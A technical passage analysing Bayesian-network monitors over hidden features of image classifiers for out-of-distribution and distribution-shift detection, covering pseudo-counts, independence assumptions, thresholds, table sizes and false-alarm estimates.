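The textbook suggests choosing the pseudo-count by asking how much more one should believe in a value after seeing it once than after never seeing it. If every interval has the same pseudo-count *c*, an interval with one training input gets (1 + *c*)/*c* times the probability of an empty interval in the same row. This ratio is 2 for *c* = 1 and 101 for *c* = 0.01.

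Pseudo-counts work well for zeros in rows that have data. With *c* = 1, the probability of *g*₂ = L in the LH row rises from 0 to 1/102, or about 1%. If the row held only two inputs, it would rise to 1/4. The penalty for a missing combination therefore grows with the evidence that it is rare, whereas an unsmoothed zero is the same however much evidence there is.

Pseudocounts do not help in an empty row. Each entry becomes *c*/(2*c*) = 0.5, however small *c* is, which is the same as filling the row uniformly. With *c* = 1 throughout, (H, L, L, L) still has a probability of about 0.05, while (L, H, L, L) has about 0.0015. Neither combination occurred in training, but the first, whose parent combination was also unseen, is 34 times as probable as the second, whose parent combination was seen.

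Pseudo-counts also remove exact zeros, so a monitor that uses them needs a threshold instead of a test for zero. In pomegranate, a Python library for probability models, the pseudo-count of a categorical distribution defaults to 0, so the developer has to switch smoothing on. This default does not determine how the library handles an empty row. Before trusting a monitor built with any such library, it is worth fitting a small network like the one above and checking the probability of an HL input.

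A sensible compromise would be to use small pseudo-counts in rows that have data and a separate alarm for empty rows.

### Linking features within a layer

The third remedy changes the graph. If the developer adds an arrow from *f*₁ to *f*₂, the table of *f*₂ gets one row for each interval of *f*₁:

| *f*₁ | *f*₂ = L | *f*₂ = H |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| H | 0 | 1 |

HL now has probability 0.5 × 0 = 0, whatever number fills the empty row in the tables of *g*₁ and *g*₂. The eight combinations that occurred now have probabilities equal to their actual shares. For example, (L, L, L, L) gets 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.30.

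A structure-learning program could find this arrow, which the fixed graph leaves out. Such programs usually add an arrow if it raises the logarithm of the training data's probability by more than a penalty for the extra table entries. Here the gain is about 423, far more than the penalty of about 3.5 (half the logarithm of 1,000) under the Bayesian information criterion, a common choice.

Edges within a layer make the tables larger. Representing all dependences in a layer with three features requires making the first feature a parent of the second, and the first two parents of the third. In later layers, these parents are added to the three from the preceding layer, which multiplies the number of rows. Allowing each feature at most one parent from its own layer, the one with the strongest dependence, keeps the tables smaller. This would completely fix the problem in the example, but it can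 miss unusual combinations of three features in which every pair is ordinary.

### Independence within a layer

Whether the missing arrows matter in practice depends on how strongly the features of a layer depend on each other. Principal components are uncorrelated over the training data, which might seem to settle the matter for the first chosen layer. It doesn't. The counts in the example are compatible with two perfectly uncorrelated components:

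| Training inputs | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −10 | −2 | LL |
| 100 | −10 | 8 | LH |
| 500 | 10 | 0 | HH |

Both features have mean 0, and the products *f*₁ × *f*₂ also average to 0, so the correlation is zero. With a boundary at 0 for *f*₁ and at −1 for *f*₂, the intervals are those of the example, and HL is empty. The 100 inputs with a very high *f*₂ cancel out the correlation, but after discretisation each counts the same as any other input.

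The graph assumes that *g*₁ and *g*₂, in the second chosen layer, are independent once *f*₁ and *f*₂ are known. This would be true given the first layer's full activations, because they determine every later value. But those activations can still vary a lot when *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both high, and this variation affects both *g*₁ and *g*₂, so the two may still be correlated.

In the HH row, *g*₁ is low for 100 of the 500 inputs and *g*₂ for 250. The comparison above assumed that both are low together for 50 inputs, as independence would imply. The tables would be the same if that number were 100 or 0. If it were 0, (H, H, L, L) would never have occurred, but the network would still give it a probability of 0.03. The alarm for empty rows wouldn't help, since HH is the most common parent combination.

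### Dependence on earlier layers

The graph also assumes that each chosen layer depends only on the chosen layer before it. Berthier and colleagues start from the neural network, where this is correct because they consider sequential networks, in which every layer takes its input from the preceding one. Once all the activations of a layer are known, earlier layers add no information about later ones. This remains true if the developer skips some layers, because each chosen layer still determines the next.

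(It can fail in residual networks, where some connections bypass one or more layers. If a chosen layer lies on the bypassed stretch, information can reach later layers without passing through it. Choosing layers at the points where the paths rejoin avoids this.)

Berthier and colleagues then carry the relationship over from neurons to intervals of hidden features, and this step can break it. Suppose the second chosen layer has two neurons, *u* and *v*, which are independent of each other, and each is low for half the training inputs and high for the other half. *u* varies over a wider range, so a single principal component without scaling keeps *u* and drops *v*. In the first and third chosen layers, the quantity behind *v* has the wider range, so the features there follow *v*. Call the three features *f*, *g* and *h*:

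- *f* is high exactly when *v* is high.
- *g* is high exactly when *u* is high.
- *h* is high exactly when *v* is high.

In training, *f* and *h* are always both high or both low. The second layer carries this information in *v*, but the Bayesian network includes only *g* from that layer, and *g* is unrelated to both *f* and *h*. Every table entry is therefore 0.5, and each of the eight combinations has probability 0.125, although only four occur in training. An input with *f* high and *h* low gets the same probability as any training input, even though that pairing never occurs in training.

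A sequence in which each state depends only on the previous one can lose this property if we observe only part of each state. Three features per layer are unlikely to retain everything that connects the layers on either side.

A developer can measure the problem with the conditional mutual information, which is the amount of information that *f* gives about *h* when *g* is already known:

*I*(*f*; *h* | *g*) = Σ *P*(*f*, *g*, *h*) log₂ [ *P*(*f*, *h* | *g*) / ( *P*(*f* | *g*) *P*(*h* | *g*) ) ]

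The sum runs over all combinations, with probabilities taken directly from the training counts. It is 0 if the assumption holds and 1 bit in the example, the largest possible value for features with two intervals. With few inputs per combination, the estimate is too high even for independent features. To correct for this, one can shuffle the values of *h* among inputs with the same *g*, recompute the sum, and see how far the original sum exceeds the new one. The same calculation works for two features of one layer, given their parents.

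By the lemma above, if the monitor flags only exact zeros, wrong independence assumptions cause missed inputs but no extra false alarms on the training data. A monitor that flags low probabilities can make both errors. In the first example, (L, L, L, L) is by far the most common combination, with 30% of the inputs, but the Bayesian network gives it the same probability as (L, H, L, H), which has only 5%.

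### Are the arrows causal?

Berthier and colleagues derive the graph from a "causal relationship assumption", and Alshareef and colleagues say they study the "causality relation between features". This causal language has some basis, because the activations of one layer in the neural network cause those of the next, and the graph's arrows run in the same direction.

The tables only record which intervals occurred together. Suppose a chosen layer has two neurons, *a* and *b*, that always have the same value in training, and the next layer uses only *b*. The first principal component is *f* = (*a* + *b*)/√2, and the conditional table will show that a feature *g* of the next layer is high whenever *f* is high. If we change the activations by hand while the network is running, raising either neuron by the same amount increases *f* equally, but only raising *b* changes *g*.

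How *f* affects *g* thus depends on which activations one changes to move *f*. A principal component of 4,608 activations can move in a vast number of ways, and the table gives the relationship for the ways that natural pictures move it.

This limits how the Bayesian network can be used for explanation. An analyst may say that inputs with a high *f* usually have a high *g*, but not that *g* is high because *f* is. It does not affect the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which relies on co-occurrence in the training data.

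### Tables from interventions

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg had already built a similar Bayesian network in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018). Theirs has a better claim to causality because they changed features inside the neural network and recorded the effects. They aimed to explain classifications and did not test whether their method could detect unfamiliar inputs.

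The features came from autoencoders, which compress activations into a code and then reconstruct the activations from it. Each code consists of several small images, one per feature. Three or four autoencoders were placed at evenly spaced points among the convolutional layers and trained in order, starting with the earliest. Training penalised differences between the original and reconstructed activations, but put much more weight on keeping the classifier's output probabilities the same. A further penalty favoured sparse, spatially smooth codes, in the hope that people would find them easier to interpret.

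The researchers then ran training pictures through the classifier with the autoencoders in place. On each run, they independently set each feature image to zero with probability 0.1 and recorded the effects on later layers. They averaged each feature image into a single number, split the range of that number into two intervals, and fitted the conditional probability tables to the resulting data.

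Harradon and colleagues also assumed that every feature depends on all the features of the preceding coded layer. They mention learning the graph from data, but only as future work. However, their earliest features have parents, namely the picture's class label and any other labels it comes with.

They define causation through interventions, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To set a variable *xᵢ* to a value by force, one removes the arrows that lead into it and keeps the rest:

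*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | do(*xᵢ*)) = product of *P*(*xⱼ* | parents of *xⱼ*) over all *j* other than *i*

This applies to combinations in which *xᵢ* has the forced value, and all other combinations have probability zero. The causal effect of *xᵢ* on the output is the output's probability under the intervention minus its probability without it. This difference is averaged over the values of *xᵢ*, weighted by their probabilities.

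In a pedestrian-detection classifier, the largest average effect of any feature was 0.175. The average effect was 0.097 for a feature that seems to follow a person's outline and 0.0007 for one that seems to respond to feet. The authors conclude that visible feet may have little influence on this classifier. They don't compare these estimates with the change in output when a feature is removed, so the accuracy of the causal model is still unknown.

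Interventions do help separate the effects of *a* and *b* on *g*. Suppose both are coded features, each high for half the pictures and always equal to the other. Without interventions, the combinations LH and HL never occur, so nobody can tell which feature affects *g*. Setting each to zero with probability 0.1 makes LH and HL each occur in 4.5% of the data, and *g* follows *b* in both. The decoder also determines how the activations change when a feature goes to zero, which removes the ambiguity of the principal component. If *b* were missing from the graph, however, most of the misleading association between *a* and *g* would remain, since 90% of the values of *a* would still be natural.

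These interventions would make a monitor less reliable because they fill the empty rows of the tables with combinations that no training picture produced. An unfamiliar picture with such a combination would then look familiar. Plain counting on unaltered training inputs therefore suits monitoring better than Harradon and colleagues' method, which suits explanation, even though the two Bayesian networks have almost the same graph.

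## Flagging single inputs and detecting shifts in the data

Once the probability tables are complete, the monitor can score each new picture as it arrives. The tables can also help detect a change in the whole stream of pictures and find odd training examples.

### The run-time check

The classifier processes each new picture as usual, and the monitor copies the activations of the chosen layers. The monitor converts these activations into hidden features and assigns each feature to an interval, the same way as for a training picture. It then looks up one table entry per feature and multiplies the entries to get the joint probability.

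This adds little computation. With nine linear features, the monitor for the digit classifier of Alshareef and colleagues needs 3 × 5,832 = 17,496 multiplications to compute the features and eight more to combine the table entries. The classifier has about 312,000 weights and constants, and its convolutional layers use each weight at many positions, so it does far more arithmetic than the monitor. In practice, a program would add the logarithms of the entries instead of multiplying the entries themselves, which avoids extremely small numbers without changing the ranking of pictures.

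### An exact zero

Berthier and colleagues flag an input if its joint probability is exactly zero. This probability is a product of entries from the Bayesian network's conditional probability tables, so every flagged input can be traced to at least one zero entry.

In the worked example, all 400 training inputs with *f*₁ and *f*₂ low also had *g*₁ low. A new picture with the intervals (L, L, H, H) therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.25 = 0. The probability would still be zero if *g*₂ were low. The zero comes from row LL of the table for *g*₁, so an operator can tell that the second chosen layer responded in a way it never did for training pictures with the same first-layer intervals.

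The entry doesn't show which of the three features is unusual. The probability would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.05 if *g*₁ were low, or 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 if *f*₂ were high, and either change would stop the alarm. The operator can compare the new picture with some of the 400 training pictures in the LL row, which is probably more informative than the number of a principal component. Extended intervals make it easier to trace an alarm to a feature in the first chosen layer, because a value outside the training range has probability zero in that feature's own table, which involves no other feature.

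Developers can also examine the zeros in the conditional tables before putting the monitor into service. Berthier and colleagues regard each zero as a missing training example, and suggest tracing it back to a region of the input space that the training data doesn't cover. Developers could then collect more pictures from that region. But some combinations of feature values may be absent because no realistic picture produces them, and the tables don't distinguish these from gaps in the training data.

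### What the lemma guarantees

By Lemma 1 of the 2021 paper, every input used to fill the tables has a positive joint probability, which is why Berthier and colleagues call their abstraction "sound". A monitor that uses the zero rule therefore raises no false alarms on those inputs.

This is a weak guarantee, because a Bayesian network with equal probabilities throughout each row would also satisfy it and would never flag anything. Alshareef and colleagues used 20,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures to fill the tables, so the lemma doesn't apply to the other 40,000.

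Nor does it limit false alarms on new ordinary pictures or ensure that the monitor catches strange ones.

Berthier and colleagues also argue from the lemma that it is reasonable to treat outliers of the Bayesian network as outliers of the neural network. But the lemma only implies that a flagged input was not in the dataset used to fill the Bayesian network's tables, and that is true of nearly every new picture, so experiments are needed to show whether flagged pictures are more unusual than unflagged ones.

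### A threshold on the joint probability

The zero rule ignores the difference between a probability of 0.1 and one of 0.0000001. A softer rule flags an input *x* if

log *P*(*x*) < λ

where λ is a threshold that the developer sets with held-out data, meaning ordinary pictures used neither to train the classifier nor to fill the tables. If λ is the 1st percentile of their log-probabilities, about 1% of ordinary pictures will trigger an alarm. With 10,000 held-out pictures, the actual false-alarm rate will typically be within about 0.1 percentage points of that target. With 500, the typical error is about 0.4 points.

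Whether a 1% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how rare strange pictures are. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 pictures a day, ten of which are strange, and the monitor catches eight of the ten. At that rate, it also flags about 100 ordinary pictures, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

The developer can't always get the rate they want, because the joint probability takes a limited number of values. In the worked example, the lowest positive value is 0.03, which 10% of the training inputs share, so a threshold flags either none of the training inputs or at least 10% of them. Ties matter less with nine features of five intervals each, which allow almost two million combinations. If more than 1% of the held-out pictures have probability zero, their log probability is minus infinity. The 1st percentile is then minus infinity too, and every finite threshold flags more than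 1% of ordinary pictures. Pseudo-counts avoid this.

### The smallest entry as an alternative

The monitor could instead put a threshold on the smallest of the entries that it looks up. If the threshold only catches exact zeros, this is the same rule as before. Otherwise the two scores can rank pictures very differently, as three hypothetical inputs with nine features show:

| Table entries | Joint probability | Smallest entry |
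|---|---|---|
| Nine entries of 0.2 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 |
| Eight entries of 0.5 and one of 0.001 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| Nine entries of 0.05 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.05 |

The input with nine entries of 0.2 may be perfectly ordinary. If each row spreads its probability evenly over five intervals, every input that uses those rows gets the same score. Yet its joint probability is lower than that of the input with an entry of 0.001, which did something that only one training input in a thousand did under the same conditions. The smallest entry ranks these two correctly. It is much less sensitive to the input with nine entries of 0.05, where each feature is only mildly unusual but the accumulation is remarkable. (How remarkable depends on the independence assumptions. If features in a layer tend to be unusual together, the joint probability exaggerates the oddity.)

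The smallest entry is also easier to trace, since it identifies one row of one table. But it needs its own threshold, set on held-out data. Each ordinary picture has nine entries, so well over 1% of ordinary pictures can have at least one entry below 0.01.

One way to correct for evenly spread rows is to replace each entry with a p-value. This is the total probability of all intervals in the row that are no more probable than the observed one. An entry of 0.2 in an even row of five then has a p-value of 1, while the entry of 0.001 still has a p-value close to 0.001. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) describes an existing method of this kind, Membership Circuits, which combines p-values from many nodes into one score per input. Membership Circuits works on probabilistic circuits, models that build a joint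 distribution from sums and products of simpler ones. With the Liverpool tables, a developer could use the smallest p-value to find single odd entries and the product of the p-values to find many mildly odd ones.

### Refitting the tables to detect a shift

To detect a distribution shift, Berthier and colleagues propose re-estimating the probability tables from recent inputs and comparing the new tables with the originals. The features, intervals and arrows stay the same, and the recent inputs need no labels.

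Suppose that 1,000 recent inputs in the worked example consist of 100 with LL, 100 with LH and 800 with HH, and that *g*₁ and *g*₂ behave as before in each row. The conditional tables stay the same, but the probability of being low falls from 0.5 to 0.2 for *f*₁ and from 0.4 to 0.1 for *f*₂. The zero rule flags none of these inputs because all their combinations are familiar. Comparing the probabilities shows that the change is in the first chosen layer and that the relationship between the layers is intact.

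The 2021 paper doesn't specify how to measure the difference between tables. Alshareef and colleagues used the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding entries. They took a sample of training inputs, moved one feature of each input to a neighbouring interval, refitted the tables and compared them with the originals. In one example, moving a second-layer feature produced a mean squared error of 0.0113 in the table of a third-layer feature, a typical change of about 0.11 per entry.

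The experiment changed only the recorded interval of one first-layer feature, so any table that doesn't involve this feature kept exactly the same counts. This explains why the change had no effect on the third layer's tables, a result the paper describes as surprising. Fog or a dirty lens would alter the activations themselves, and the change could spread through every later layer.

A drawback of mean squared error for monitoring is that it doesn't distinguish something entirely new from a rare event becoming slightly less rare. A change in probability from 0 to 0.05 counts the same as one from 0.5 to 0.55. In a row with two intervals, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, is about 14 times as large for the first change as for the second. The related Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if recent inputs land on an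 entry that was zero in training, so one corrupted picture would set off an alarm.

### How many inputs a comparison needs

Even without a shift, two samples give somewhat different tables. For an entry with true probability *p*, estimated from *n* training inputs and *m* recent inputs in the same row, the expected squared difference is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

An unweighted average of the squared differences over all entries could consist mostly of noise from rarely used rows. The LH row in the worked example has 100 training inputs, and a batch of 50 recent inputs would contain only about five that use it. For an entry of 0.5 in that row, chance alone produces an expected squared difference of 0.25 × (1/100 + 1/5) = 0.0525. A real change from 0.2 to 0.3 in the HH row, which half of all inputs use, would contribute only 0.01.

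The developer can weight each row by its share of the inputs, or divide each squared difference by the expected value above. Dividing makes rows of different sizes comparable, but it fails for entries of exactly 0 or 1, because the formula then gives an expected value of zero. With either method, the operator still needs about 200 recent inputs in the HH row, or about 400 in total, to make the change from 0.2 to 0.3 three times as large as its standard error. Nine features with more intervals would spread the same inputs over many more rows.

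An alarm threshold can be set by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out data, comparing each with the training tables, and taking a high percentile of the resulting distances, such as the 99th. If the inputs are video frames, each batch should consist of consecutive frames. These are nearly identical, so they contain much less information than the same number of unrelated pictures, and a threshold based on unrelated pictures would raise constant false alarms.

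Bhumika K and colleagues derive their alarm level from the model itself and need no held-out data. They compute the probability of each input at many nodes of a probabilistic circuit, average these values over a batch of *T* inputs, and measure the distance between this average and the one that the circuit predicts. The alarm goes off if the distance exceeds approximately

√( tr(Σ)/*T* + (*z*/*T*) × √(2 tr(Σ²)) )

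Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the node values, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and *z* sets the false-alarm rate. The threshold is proportional to 1/√*T*, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. Bhumika K and colleagues report better shift detection on tabular data and MNIST than with the joint likelihood alone, and the separate node values also help show which variables changed.

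The same calculation would be risky with the Liverpool network because the calculation assumes that ordinary data follow the model's distribution. In the worked example, the network gives (L, L, L, L) only half its actual share, so a large enough batch of ordinary inputs would look like a shift. Refitting avoids this false alarm because ordinary data produce about the same tables whether or not the independence assumptions hold. But it misses any shift that leaves all the tables unchanged, such as a change in how often *g*₁ and *g*₂ are low together in the HH row.

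An operator can also keep the original tables and look for a shift in the inputs' joint probabilities. Alshareef and colleagues did this for adversarial inputs, using ten distances, including the Euclidean, cosine and Jensen–Shannon distances. Several of these compare two lists item by item, here the probabilities of 10,000 test pictures and of their altered versions. Recent inputs in operation have no such counterparts, and even two samples of ordinary pictures would be far apart item by item. An operator should therefore compare the distributions of the probabilities, for example by their averages or histograms.

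### Searching for odd training examples

Berthier and colleagues also propose using the tables in reverse, by filling them with test data and then looking for training examples that land on low entries. The test data would need to be representative of realistic inputs. They connect this with unintended memorisation, in which a neural network stores details of unusual training examples, possibly at the expense of its performance on new data. The paper includes no experiment on this proposal.

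The change of dataset matters because, by the lemma, every training example has a positive probability in tables filled with the training data. The developer could instead keep the training tables and subtract each example's own contribution before scoring it. An example that is alone in its table entry would then get a zero, or an empty row if no other example shares its parent combination. This would avoid filling the tables with MNIST's test set, which has only 10,000 pictures and so leaves more entries empty than the training set would.

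A low score would show only that an example has unusual features, not that the network memorised it. To test for memorisation, one could retrain the network without the example and see whether its prediction for that example changes. Unusual examples aren't necessarily harmful, since a rare way of writing a 7 may help the classifier recognise similar 7s. The search might also miss mislabelled examples. If the output layer isn't in the graph, an ordinary picture of a 3 labelled 8 could well have ordinary features.

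### When strange inputs look probable

Every threshold on the joint probability assumes that strange inputs are improbable. Research on deep generative models, neural networks that learn a probability distribution over whole images, has cast doubt on this. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on one collection of pictures and tested it on another. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

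| Training collection | Test pictures from the same collection | Foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

In both cases, the model gave the foreign pictures a higher likelihood than pictures like those it was trained on. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference from the house numbers is about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, far worse than guessing. The effect isn't symmetric, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood.

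One explanation is that the most probable outcome need not be a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 0.00003, and we would almost always see several tails. A run of 100 heads would therefore be suspicious, even though no other sequence is more probable. A typicality test accounts for this by flagging inputs whose log-probability is too far from the average in either direction.

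With nine tosses, however, all nine land heads 39% of the time, so the most probable result is also a common one. The gap between probable and typical grows with the number of variables, and a Bayesian network with nine nodes has very few. Kim and colleagues' results on 47 tabular datasets, most of which have fewer than 100 variables, are consistent with this. Flagging low likelihoods gave an average AUROC of about 86%, the best of 14 methods, and the inversion was rare. They attribute this to the low number of variables and the weak correlations between them. However, they count an inversion only if most other methods do clearly better, so a dataset on which likelihood did worse than guessing didn't count because many other methods also did badly.

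Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem that does not depend on the number of variables. For continuous data, likelihood is a density, or probability per unit of length or volume. Stretching part of an axis lowers the density there, even though the objects are the same. A transformation can even give every point the same density, which makes thresholds useless however well the density is estimated.

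Table entries are probabilities of whole intervals, so stretching an axis and its interval boundaries together doesn't change them. But the scores still depend on where the boundaries are, which is a similar problem. Equal-count bins give every interval of a first-layer feature the same probability, much like Le Lan and Dinh's transformation. Splitting an interval with probability 0.4 into four equal parts lowers the score of every input in it, even though none of them has become more unusual. The zero rule is less sensitive to this, since splitting an interval can't make an existing zero positive, though it can create new zeros.

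The Liverpool method also uses hidden features instead of pixels, which may be an advantage. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one generative model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on the late-layer activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The pixel model again gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but the activation model separated the two collections much better. However, performance depends heavily on which network supplies the activations. The paper also tested two image networks trained without labels, using ImageNet as the ordinary data and four foreign collections. The average AUROC was 93% for activations from DINOv2 and 64% for those from MAE. MAE's activations gave only 41% on one foreign collection, so the inversion can also occur with hidden features.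 These late-layer results are also weak evidence about the first chosen layer of the Liverpool networks, which is much closer to the pixels.

Even with nine discrete features, the network could still assign foreign pictures higher probabilities than familiar ones if the foreign pictures concentrate in the most common intervals. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that generative models show this problem most when the training data are more complex than the foreign data. A blank or blurred picture might have a similar effect here, since it may activate few neurons strongly.

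Suppose one interval in every row has probability 0.4 and the other four have 0.15 each. A picture in the most common interval of all nine features has a joint probability of 0.4⁹, or about 0.00026, roughly 200 times that of a typical picture. The monitor can't flag it without also flagging the five or so training pictures in 20,000 with the same combination. But if every recent picture looks like this, refitting the tables would raise the entries of 0.4 to 1, and the shift would be obvious within a few dozen inputs.

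Similarly, Alshareef and colleagues mention that adversarial inputs may match the Bayesian network "too well". The distances they use measure how much the probabilities change but not in which direction, so a large distance doesn't imply that a threshold on low probabilities would catch the altered pictures.

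## How table size limits the number of features and intervals

Every rule for flagging inputs relies on the entries of the conditional probability tables. These tables grow so quickly with the number of features per layer that a developer can keep only a few features in each layer. In most designs, the tables become too large to estimate from the training data well before they become too large for the computer's memory.

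### How the tables grow

In one of Alshareef's examples, each chosen layer has two features with three intervals each. A feature in a later layer then has 3 × 3 = 9 parent combinations, and its table needs three entries for each, or 27 in total. In general, *p* features with *m* intervals each have *m*ᵖ combinations, so a child with *m* intervals of its own needs

*m*ᵖ × *m* = *m*ᵖ⁺¹

entries.

Here *p* is the number of hidden features, not the number of neurons. The first chosen layer of the digit classifier has 4,608 activations and the second has 1,024, but each has three features, so the tables of their children are the same size. Adding neurons to a layer slows down the classifier and the extraction of features, but doesn't change the size of the tables. For 4,608 activations, the covariance matrix in PCA has about 21 million entries, and doubling the number of neurons would quadruple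 that.

| Features in the preceding layer | Intervals per feature | Parent combinations | Entries per table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 625 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 12 (ten plus two extended) | 1,728 | 20,736 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |

Table size grows exponentially with the number of features but not with the number of intervals, although Berthier and colleagues describe it as exponential in both. Going from five to ten intervals with three parents makes a table 16 times as large, while going from five to ten parents with ten intervals makes it 100,000 times as large.

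This is why Alshareef and colleagues kept only three features per layer, which let them use five or ten intervals and still have "reasonably-sized probability tables". Their Bayesian network has six conditional tables and three small tables for the first chosen layer. With ten intervals, these tables have 60,030 entries in total. A fourth feature in each layer would raise the total to 800,040, more than twice the number of weights and constants in the digit classifier that the Bayesian network is supposed to summarise.

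Adding a layer increases the number of table entries much less than adding a feature to every layer. A fourth chosen layer with three features brings the total to only 90,030 entries, even though both designs have twelve features. A developer who can add a few more features should therefore probably spread them over more layers, unless three features clearly miss too much of a layer.

Most of the extra entries that extended intervals add in the table above are unnecessary. With ten ordinary and two extended intervals, 728 of the 1,728 parent combinations include a value outside the training range, so no training input can have them. Each of the other 1,000 combinations has a row of twelve entries, two of which are always zero. Only 10,000 of the 20,736 entries can therefore be positive, the same number as without extended intervals. A program can leave out the rest and instead compare each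 feature with its smallest and largest training values.

### Too few inputs for too many rows

With three parents and ten intervals, 20,000 training inputs give an average of 20 inputs per parent combination, or two per table entry. The table takes up about 80 kilobytes, so memory is not a problem. With five parents, the table still takes up only 8 megabytes, but at least 80% of its 100,000 rows are empty because 20,000 inputs can fall in at most 20,000 of them.

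A zero means little in a row with few inputs, as the worked example showed. An interval with a true probability of 5% has a 36% chance of never occurring among 20 training inputs. With five intervals, the average row has 160 inputs, and the chance falls to about one in 3,700. But ordinary pictures cluster in certain combinations, so many rows have far fewer inputs than the average.

In *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Briglia and Mariani (2026) measured how quickly the tables improve with more data. They generated inputs from artificial Bayesian networks with 50 nodes, so they knew the true probabilities. For each row, they computed the total variation distance between the true and estimated probabilities, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no interval in common. The error fell from 0.098 with 4,096 training inputs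 to 0.024 with 65,536. Sixteen times as many inputs cut the error to about a quarter, as expected if the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs.

By the same rule, filling the Liverpool tables with all 60,000 MNIST training pictures instead of 20,000 would reduce the error by only about 40%. The counts don't use labels, so a developer could also add unlabelled pictures from the same source, which are usually easier to get. But a fourth parent with ten intervals would require ten times as many inputs to keep the same average number per row.

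### Estimating false alarms from the counts

Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2022 one estimates how often the zero rule flags ordinary inputs. The Good–Turing estimate, used earlier for unseen parent combinations, also applies to single table entries. The chance that a new ordinary input lands on an empty entry of a table roughly equals the share of training inputs that are alone in their entry.

Suppose 20,000 training inputs produce the following counts for one feature with three parents:

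| | Five intervals | Ten intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table | 625 | 10,000 |
| Entries with no training input | 150 | 6,800 |
| Entries with exactly one | 40 | 900 |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The larger table produces more false alarms, but it also has more empty entries to catch strange inputs. If a strange input landed on an entry at random, the zero rule would flag it 24% of the time with five intervals and 68% of the time with ten. Real inputs don't land at random, so these percentages only illustrate the trade-off.

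The false-alarm rate for the whole Bayesian network can't exceed the sum of the rates for its tables. If all six conditional tables had the counts above, this sum would be 1.2% with five intervals and 27% with ten. The first layer's tables have so few entries that they add almost nothing. The sum overstates the rate because a new parent combination has an empty row in all three tables of the next layer, so it is counted three times. A better estimate is the share of training inputs for which the input is the only one in at least one of its nine table entries, since this counts each input once.

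A developer can even get a rough limit before looking at any data. If an entry has true probability *q*, the chance that all *N* training inputs miss it and a new input then lands on it is *q*(1 − *q*)ᴺ. This is largest when *q* is about 1/*N*, where it is about 1/(*eN*), with *e* ≈ 2.718. A table with *K* entries therefore has an expected false-alarm rate of at most

*K* / (*eN*)

however the inputs are distributed. For 20,000 inputs, the limit is about 1.1% for a table with 625 entries and 18% for one with 10,000. Over six tables, it comes to about 7% with five intervals, but with ten it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

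These estimates can be too low because developers often enlarge a training set with slightly shifted or rotated copies of its pictures. A picture and its copy may well fall into the same entry, which then has two inputs instead of one and drops out of the Good–Turing count, even though the copy adds little new information. It is worth checking the rate on held-out data before using the monitor.

### Storing, filling and looking up

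With ten intervals per feature, all the tables together take up about half a megabyte for three features per layer and about 80 megabytes for five. With ten features per layer, a single table would need 800 gigabytes.

Filling the tables is fast. Each training input adds one to a single entry in each table, so the time depends mainly on the number of inputs and nodes. Briglia and Mariani filled the tables of 1,000-node networks in about two seconds with their own library, NBN, and in about ten seconds with pgmpy, an established Python library.

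Looking up a new input is also fast, because the monitor has the interval of every feature. With ten intervals numbered from 0 to 9, it can read the intervals of the three parents and the child as a four-digit number. Parents in intervals 3, 0 and 7 and a child in interval 2 give entry 3,072. A lookup in a table with a million entries therefore takes hardly more work than in one with a thousand.

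The largest table in the Liverpool experiments seems to be one Alshareef built to predict labels. She added a tenth node for the label, with all nine features as parents. Each feature has four intervals, so the node has 4⁹ = 262,144 parent combinations, and with ten labels its table has about 2.6 million entries. She writes that any larger network would be too computationally demanding to run on a CPU.

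The table takes up only about 21 megabytes, so the computational load probably comes from how the software builds or queries it. Lack of data seems to me a more serious problem than lack of computing power, because even all 60,000 MNIST training pictures could cover at most 23% of the rows.

### Queries with unobserved features

Some queries specify the values of only some features in the Bayesian network. For example, an analyst may want to know how often a feature of the third chosen layer is high, given the value of one feature of the first. This requires adding up the probabilities of all combinations of values for the features in between. Computing such sums is called inference, and it can become infeasible even when the tables fit in memory.

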